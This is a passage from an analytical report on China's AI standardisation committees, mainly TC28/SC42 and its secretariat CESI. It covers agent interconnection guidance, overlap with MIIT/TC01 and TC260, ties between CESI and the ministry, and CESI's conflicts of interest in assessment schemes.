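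GB/T 46347-2025, published in October 2025, sets out how to assess an organisation's ability to manage the risks of an AI product. Its risk management process draws on an international standard, ISO/IEC 23894, but it is not an adoption of that standard. It adds a Chinese assessment model, with risk levels, elements of risk and required capabilities, and a quantitative method for working out the level. AI developers, users and outside assessors can apply it. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 23894 would recognise the process but would still need the Chinese assessment to obtain a rating.

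### Posts and standards in JTC 1/SC 42

In December 2025, more than 100 Chinese experts were registered in JTC 1/SC 42, and Chinese experts had led the work on six of its published documents. They convened two of its five working groups, on data and on computational approaches to AI, and one was also secretary of the second group.

| Document | Subject | Type |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5259-4 | Data quality for machine learning | International standard |
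| ISO/IEC 5392 | Reference architecture of knowledge engineering | International standard |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Measuring the performance of classification systems | Technical specification |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability of automated AI systems | Technical specification |
| ISO/IEC TR 17903 | Computing devices for machine learning | Technical report |
| ISO/IEC TR 24372 | Computational approaches for AI systems | Technical report |

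Only two of the six documents are full international standards. Technical specifications cover subjects not ready for a full standard, and technical reports give information but set no requirements. Chinese experts have therefore shaped fewer binding choices than the total of six suggests, although early documents can lead to stronger ones. For example, one of five further projects under Chinese leadership would replace the specification on classification with a broader full standard.

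The data quality standard may have had the most influence abroad. Fan Kefeng, a vice president of CESI, said in November 2026 that "relevant EU bodies" had adopted it as an important technical reference for assessing whether AI complies with the rules (Science and Technology Daily, *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, 2026). Fan did not name the bodies, and a technical reference carries less weight than a legal requirement.

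At the same press conference, SAMR said China was leading 78 AI standards in ISO and IEC, 29 of them foundational and 49 for particular industries, as reported by 王 (2026) in *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准*. These figures include projects still in development and extend well beyond TC28's work. Fifteen standards organisations were behind the 49 industrial projects, in fields including smart cities, logistics, water supply and the maintenance of factory equipment. Eleven months earlier, TC28/SC42 had reported 11 published and current projects in JTC 1/SC 42.

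### From project number to publication: GB/Z 185-2026

GB/Z 185-2026, a seven-part guidance document on connecting AI agents, is the clearest example of how TC28/SC42 handles a new technology. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks, often by calling other software. Without common rules, an agent from one company may be unable to find or work with an agent from another.

Part 1 of the series, the general architecture, was project 20254281-Z-469, in which the first four digits give the year. Parts 2 to 7 had consecutive numbers, 20254969 to 20254974, so they probably entered the plan together, some time after Part 1.

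Suppose a travel agent program needs a bank's agent to make a payment. Part 2 covers the codes that identify each agent, and Part 3 covers how those identities are managed. Part 4 covers how the bank's agent describes itself, and Part 5 covers how the travel agent finds it. Part 6 covers how the two interact, and Part 7 covers how an agent calls a tool, such as a payment program.

All seven parts were still in development in December 2025. On 2 June 2026, more than 100 people, including experts from the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and the China Financial Certification Authority, met to review the series, which already had its final number. An MIIT official opened the meeting. 第一财经's *AI进化速递丨《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布* (2026) reported the release on 26 June. The seven parts are non-binding guidance, although the headline calls them "national standards".

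Guidance suits this field because agents are changing quickly and guidance can be ready sooner than a voluntary standard. In 2025, TC28/SC42 and 14 other committees planned three guidance documents on industrial AI models and aimed to finish them within nine months, half the usual limit for a voluntary standard. Companies can then try out the rules before SAC decides whether to give them more force.

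Experts on the agent projects told the December 2025 meeting that the documents might become voluntary standards after a pilot phase, or mandatory ones where there was good reason. They said the same about GB/Z 177-2026, the series on grading AI devices. So people inside the process, as well as SESEC, have raised conversion as a possibility, but SAC would have to start a new project for any conversion.

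Guidance on how agents connect can also influence companies before that. If large platforms and banks build their agents around the same identity codes and messages, smaller companies will have a strong reason to do so too. The number of companies that use GB/Z 185-2026 will therefore matter more than its formal status.

### The ministry's own AI committee

MIIT set up its own AI committee, MIIT/TC01, around the end of 2024 to write sector standards. In its first year it attracted more than 800 member organisations, formed eight working groups and took 88 standards through working group review, according to SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025*. TC28/SC42 had 602 member companies after five years, although the two committees may count members differently.

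In principle TC28/SC42 writes national standards and MIIT/TC01 writes sector standards, but in practice TC28/SC42 works on both. In embodied intelligence, for example, TC28/SC42 has a sector project on data collection (2024-1326T-SJ) and MIIT/TC01 has one on benchmark tests (2024-1328T-YD). "SJ" stands for the electronics industry and "YD" for communications. The project numbers are almost consecutive, which suggests that MIIT planned the two projects together and gave each committee a different part of the subject.

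TC28/SC42 works internationally through ISO and IEC, while MIIT/TC01 has already started an international version of its benchmark standard in the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

Documents show that the committees' subjects overlap, but not that the committees are in conflict. At the end of 2025, SESEC expected "possibly competition" between them. MIIT guides both and has reason to keep them from duplicating each other's work. In the last week of that year, its officials urged both committees, in almost the same words, to produce standards that were fast, excellent and strong. SESEC's *SAC/SC42(Artificial Intelligence) Second Standards Week in December 2025* records the version for TC28/SC42.

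### AI security in TC260

The national cybersecurity committee, SAC/TC260, overlaps with TC28/SC42 on risk. In spring 2026 it created a working group on AI security, WG9, led by Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The working group's 89 member organisations include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026*. Foreign companies can therefore take part in the technical discussion there, as Siemens did in the work on large models, even though they hold few seats on TC28.

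The 2024 guidelines make some overlap between TC28/SC42 and TC260 hard to avoid, because they put safety and security in one category. The Chinese word *anquan* means both. TC28/SC42's remit includes risk management and trustworthiness, while TC260 writes standards on AI security and on protecting AI users' data.

Agents are the clearest documented case. CAC proposed the mandatory standard on agent security that SAC launched in 2026, and China Mobile leads the drafting in WG9. The standard covers identity and tool use, which also appear in GB/Z 185-2026. It also covers human intervention in risky operations, activity records and emergency shutdown. GB/Z 185-2026 is meant to help agents work together, while the mandatory standard is meant to limit the harm they can do. A developer may still have to design a single identity system with both in mind.

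Some participants in TC260's discussions objected to making the security standard mandatory, arguing that the definition of an agent was still unclear, the technology was immature and binding rules could hold back innovation. Similar reasons support using guidance instead of binding rules for connecting agents. But the case for binding rules is stronger in security, because an insecure agent can harm its users and other people, while a company that ignores a connection protocol mostly limits its own product.

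CESI also holds TC260's secretariat, so its staff can compare the two texts while TC260 is still drafting the mandatory one.

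## What the China Electronics Standardization Institute does as secretariat

A secretariat is the organisation that handles a committee's plans, drafts, meetings, ballots and records from day to day. Under ANSI's international procedures, an ISO secretariat provides administrative and procedural support. CEN, a European standards organisation, describes a committee's secretary as a professional manager who helps the chair and keeps the committee working efficiently. Neither description includes deciding what a standard should require.

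Chinese standards committees separate the secretariat from the chair, the members and the supervising body. For example, the 2026 plan for a new committee on mechanical energy storage, *第一届全国机械储能标准化技术委员会（SAC/TC622）组成方案*, lists a chair from the power company China Southern Power Grid, a secretariat at the company's research institute, and 52 members. Guangdong's market regulator handles the committee's administration, and an industry association guides its technical work. TC28 divides the work in the same way, except that its chair comes from MIIT, which is also one of its two supervising bodies.

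The host of a secretariat has to pay for it. On a form on the website of the Beijing Administration for Market Regulation, a prospective host lists the staff, offices and yearly funds it will provide. The money covers meetings, international work, the tests needed to write standards and running the office. If the committee has international duties, the host must also give evidence of its staff's foreign language skills.

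### What the secretariat does at each stage

The national rules assign the main tasks to the committee as a whole. The committee has no employees, so the secretariat does the office work.

| Stage | Work of the secretariat | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Prepares the annual plan and the papers on each proposal | Members vote on the project; SAC approves it |
| Drafting | Organises the drafting group and follows the deadline | The drafting group writes the text |
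| Comments | Sends out the draft and collects replies | The drafters accept or reject each comment |
| Technical review | Calls the meeting and records the result | Members |
| Submission | Assembles the file for the ministry | SAC approves and issues the standard |

The work continues after a standard is published. The Ministry of Transport based the rules for its own committees, the *交通运输行业专业标准化技术委员会管理办法*, on the national rules. Under the ministry's rules, committees also promote standards, train drafters and evaluate how well standards work in practice.

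CESI has influence because it prepares what the members vote on, though it cannot approve a project, pass a draft or issue a standard. At the May 2026 plenary, the secretary-general, Liu Xiangang of CESI, presented the year's work plan and the list of priority standards, according to SESEC. Members can object to such a list, but they start from the version CESI prepared.

The secretariat's influence grows when members are passive. SESEC reported that TC28's plans in July 2025 included supporting members in duties such as voting, which suggests that some had not been taking part fully.

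### A public institute with customers

CESI dates from 1963, twenty years before TC28. It began by developing individual standards and later added testing, calibration, certification, training and industry research, according to *China Electronics Standardization institute(CESI)*, a profile on a United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) website.

CESI describes itself on the recruitment site Zhaopin as a public-interest research institution directly under MIIT. It advises the government on policy and industry management, and sells testing, calibration, certification, training and consulting to companies. It has branches in Shenzhen, Guangzhou, Shanghai and Suzhou. According to another Zhaopin advert, it also founded a company in Guangzhou that offers standards advice, testing and certification together, and has more than 2,000 square metres of laboratories for products such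 as lighting, displays and batteries.

CESI's profile does not give a budget, so it is unclear how much of its income comes from the state and how much from customers. DevelopmentAid's *CESI*, a directory entry last updated in December 2024, lists the institute's staff as 501 to 1,000.

The number of committees that CESI serves varies by source.

| Source | International bodies for which CESI is the Chinese counterpart | National committee secretariats |
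|---|---|---|
| CESI's profile on Zhaopin | 55 | 17 |
| Connectivity Standards Alliance | 54 | 11 |
| SESEC, April 2025 | 45 | not given |

The figures in CESI's job advert and in *China Electronics Standardization Institute*, a page by the Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry group for connected devices, are undated. The count of 45, in slides by SESEC (2025), may also use a narrower definition. The advert does not list CESI's 17 secretariats. CESI runs the secretariat of the national data committee, but an older count would not include it because the committee was set up in 2024.

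### CESI abroad

CESI staff hold several of China's posts in JTC 1, including the chair and the secretary of the subcommittee on brain-computer interfaces. An international secretariat is supposed to be neutral between countries, but CESI's job at home is to help prepare China's position, so it has to keep the two roles apart in this field.

CESI also signed a memorandum of understanding with the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) in June 2023, and on 20 September 2024 the two held their first exchange on international information technology standards. About 60 people took part online, according to ANSI (2024). Yu Yuntao, CESI's technical director and the chair of the brain-computer interface subcommittee, explained how the Chinese mirror committee works. Other Chinese experts described how China adopts JTC 1 standards and discussed their work on AI and outsourcing.

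Laura Lindsay, a Microsoft employee who chaired the executive board of INCITS, presented the American system. INCITS manages the US expert group for JTC 1. The participants acknowledged the differences between the two systems and said they wanted to communicate better, but ANSI's account mentions no joint proposal.

The contact predates the memorandum. According to ANSI (2010), CESI engineer Xu Dongmei was a guest researcher at ANSI until March 2010, with stays planned afterwards at the World Wide Web Consortium and IEEE.

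### The same people in the institute, the committee and the ministry

Yang Xudong's career shows how close CESI and MIIT are. In June 2025, as CESI's president, Yang wrote *大力提升电子信息企业创新速率和产品“含智量”* (Yang, 2025) to explain a new plan for digitalising electronics manufacturing. MIIT had issued the plan with the economic planning agency and the National Data Bureau. The next month, Yang presented TC28's work report at the committee's plenary, according to SESEC.

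By March 2026 a Yang Xudong was head of MIIT's Electronic Information Department, according to GMT8 Press' *The "Fifteenth Five-Year Plan" Electronic Information Manufacturing Industry Planning Symposium was held* (2026). The SESEC roster lists a vice chair of TC28 with the same name and department. They are almost certainly the same person, because the name, field and dates fit and CESI has since had a new president. However, none of these documents mentions the move.

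That president is Liu Xiangang, who was still a vice president when TC28's fifth term began in May 2026. Xinhua (2026) calls him president in *工业和信息化部将以标准引领新产业创新生态建设*, its report on a forum that CESI hosted on 13 October, where Xiong Jijun spoke for the ministry. Liu had taken over as TC28's secretary-general from Fan Kefeng, another CESI vice president, so the post stayed within the institute.

The deputy secretary-general, Dong Jian, appears on the roster under Beijing CESI Technology Co., Ltd. At the 2024 exchange with ANSI, a Dong Jian was director of CESI's Information Technology Research Center. If this is the same person, both of the committee's top administrators come from CESI, even though one counts as a company member. TC28 would then have 55 companies independent of the secretariat instead of 56.

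Moves like Yang's are useful because a former CESI president knows how standards work and which projects are late. They also weaken outside scrutiny, since Yang now leads a department that supervises work Yang was recently responsible for.

### Is TC28 an arm of the ministry?

MIIT supplies TC28's chair, and CESI, which provides the committee's staff, belongs to MIIT. TC28 also reports to MIIT on its work plans. These ties are the basis for arguing that the committee probably follows the ministry's priorities.

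MIIT has a strong position in the leadership, since it also supplies three of the five vice chairs. But SAMR has to approve the membership, and the members vote on projects and drafts. Only eight of the 114 members (7 percent) have MIIT or CESI in their listed affiliation. MIIT also supervises some of the universities and other institutes on the roster, so its real share is higher, but still far from a majority. SAMR's approval is a weaker check than the votes because it comes at the start of a term, not with each decision.

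CESI's dependence on the ministry is harder to dispute. In October 2026 its Party secretary, Zhu Xiumei, told a meeting of the institute's trade union to carry out the requirements of the ministry's Party leadership, and described the goal of making CESI the central standards institute for the whole MIIT system (MIIT 2026, *中国电子技术标准化研究院工会第十届会员代表大会第一次会议召开*). CESI's staff therefore have good reason to put the ministry's priorities first when they plan TC28's work.

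China Southern Power Grid has the same double role in the committee on mechanical energy storage, which suggests that Chinese regulators accept a close link between chair and secretariat as normal. The link could still cause harm, and a ministry has powers over an industry that a power company lacks.

TC28 reports progress on its annual plans to two MIIT departments, Electronic Information and Information Technology Development. The heads of both departments are vice chairs of TC28, so they help lead the committee whose progress they review. In February 2026, the Electronic Information Department also convened CESI and 23 national committees to review the past year's work, according to SESEC's *MIIT Reviewed Electronic Information Standardization for 2025*. Although TC28 reports its progress to MIIT, SAC decides which national projects go ahead, and MIIT has the final say only on its own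 sector standards.

Companies also do much of the drafting. According to SESEC, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and other companies, most of them Chinese, are leading the drafting of the new national standard for assessing how well businesses use AI. A ministry can ask for such a standard, but it depends on companies for much of the technical knowledge. The companies may want the same thing as the ministry, in which case their role in drafting is weak evidence that TC28 is independent.

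It is therefore fair to call the secretariat an "arm of the ministry", though the phrase is too strong for the committee as a whole. MIIT can shape TC28's agenda through CESI without controlling the members' votes. This matters most for subjects the ministry does not favour, because proposals on them may never reach the members for a vote.

### Writing standards and selling assessments

CESI's commercial work creates a separate conflict of interest, even if nobody at CESI acts on it. CESI helps write standards and also earns money from assessments, so it has a reason to prefer standards that companies need help to meet. More levels, more documents and more frequent checks can bring in business. CESI also sees drafts early, so its laboratories and consultants can prepare before their competitors do.

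ITSS, for companies that provide information technology services, is the largest assessment scheme in TC28's field. TC28's 108-member subcommittee for these services develops the ITSS standards, which cover a supplier's people, processes, technology and resources. By July 2025, nearly 6,000 companies were certified and more than 40 assessment centres in 34 cities used the scheme, according to SESEC.

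With so many centres, CESI is unlikely to do all the assessments itself, but SESEC does not name the centres' owners or say who receives the fees. If most are independent, companies have a real choice and CESI's financial interest is small, but that interest could be considerable if CESI owns some of the centres or takes a share of the fees from all of them.

CSMM, which grades how well a company develops software, is a Chinese version of the American model CMMI. It is an association standard, T/CESA 1159-2021, so unlike a national standard it does not need SAC's approval, but TC28 counts it among its four main assessment systems for software. SESEC reports that these four systems have helped more than 100 companies, a much smaller number than for ITSS.

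TC28 plans to promote CSMM and DCMM, a similar model for data management, and establish them as industry brands, which goes further than writing standards and letting the market decide whether to use them. A committee that has promoted a scheme may find it harder to admit later that the scheme costs companies too much or measures the wrong things. SESEC does not identify who earns money from CSMM assessments, so the evidence of a financial conflict is weaker than the evidence that TC28 wants the scheme to succeed.

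At its July 2025 plenary, TC28 launched a national website that combines standards on digital transformation with a way for companies to assess their own progress. Nearly 1,400 companies had done so, and the platform was also certifying 70 service providers, according to SESEC. The providers gain a recommendation from a platform linked to the national committee, which helps them compete for customers.

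At the same event, CESI and HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary, published a joint roadmap for GPMI, a standard for connecting screens, computers and other devices with one cable. Huawei has a member on TC28. Such cooperation can produce a better standard, since HiSilicon knows the technology. But a company with a rival design would have to trust CESI to handle its proposal fairly after CESI had publicly backed HiSilicon's.

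### The case for combining the roles

Laboratories learn which requirements they can measure and which are too vague to test. If the institute that runs the laboratory also helps write the standards, its engineers can pass this on before the text is final. Xiong Jijun's priorities for the new term include this kind of exchange.

Another reason is that the host has to fund the secretariat and may not be able to charge the companies that take part. According to the Shaanxi Administration for Market Regulation's *关于开展2020年度省级专业标准化技术委员会考核工作的通知* (2020), Shaanxi checked in 2020 whether its provincial committees had collected membership fees or made companies pay for projects, and treated both as violations. If national committees face similar limits, CESI needs state funding or income from other services, and banning it from commercial testing could leave less money for standards work.

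Some outside checks exist. The Safety & EMC Testing Center, a laboratory that uses CESI's web address, has belonged to an international scheme for testing electrical products since 1994, according to IECEE's *Safety & EMC Testing Center of Electronics Industry (SEC)*. CNAS, China's national accreditation body, also accredits it. Accreditation is good evidence that a laboratory can test properly, but it gives less protection against a standard that requires unnecessary tests.

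For national standards, public comment and the members' votes offer some protection against this conflict of interest, since companies that would have to pay for the tests can object. Association standards such as CSMM do not have to go through the same procedure. The conflict is most serious where TC28 promotes an association standard and CESI could earn from the assessments. CESI could reduce it by publishing its income from each scheme and keeping staff who sell assessments out of the drafting groups.
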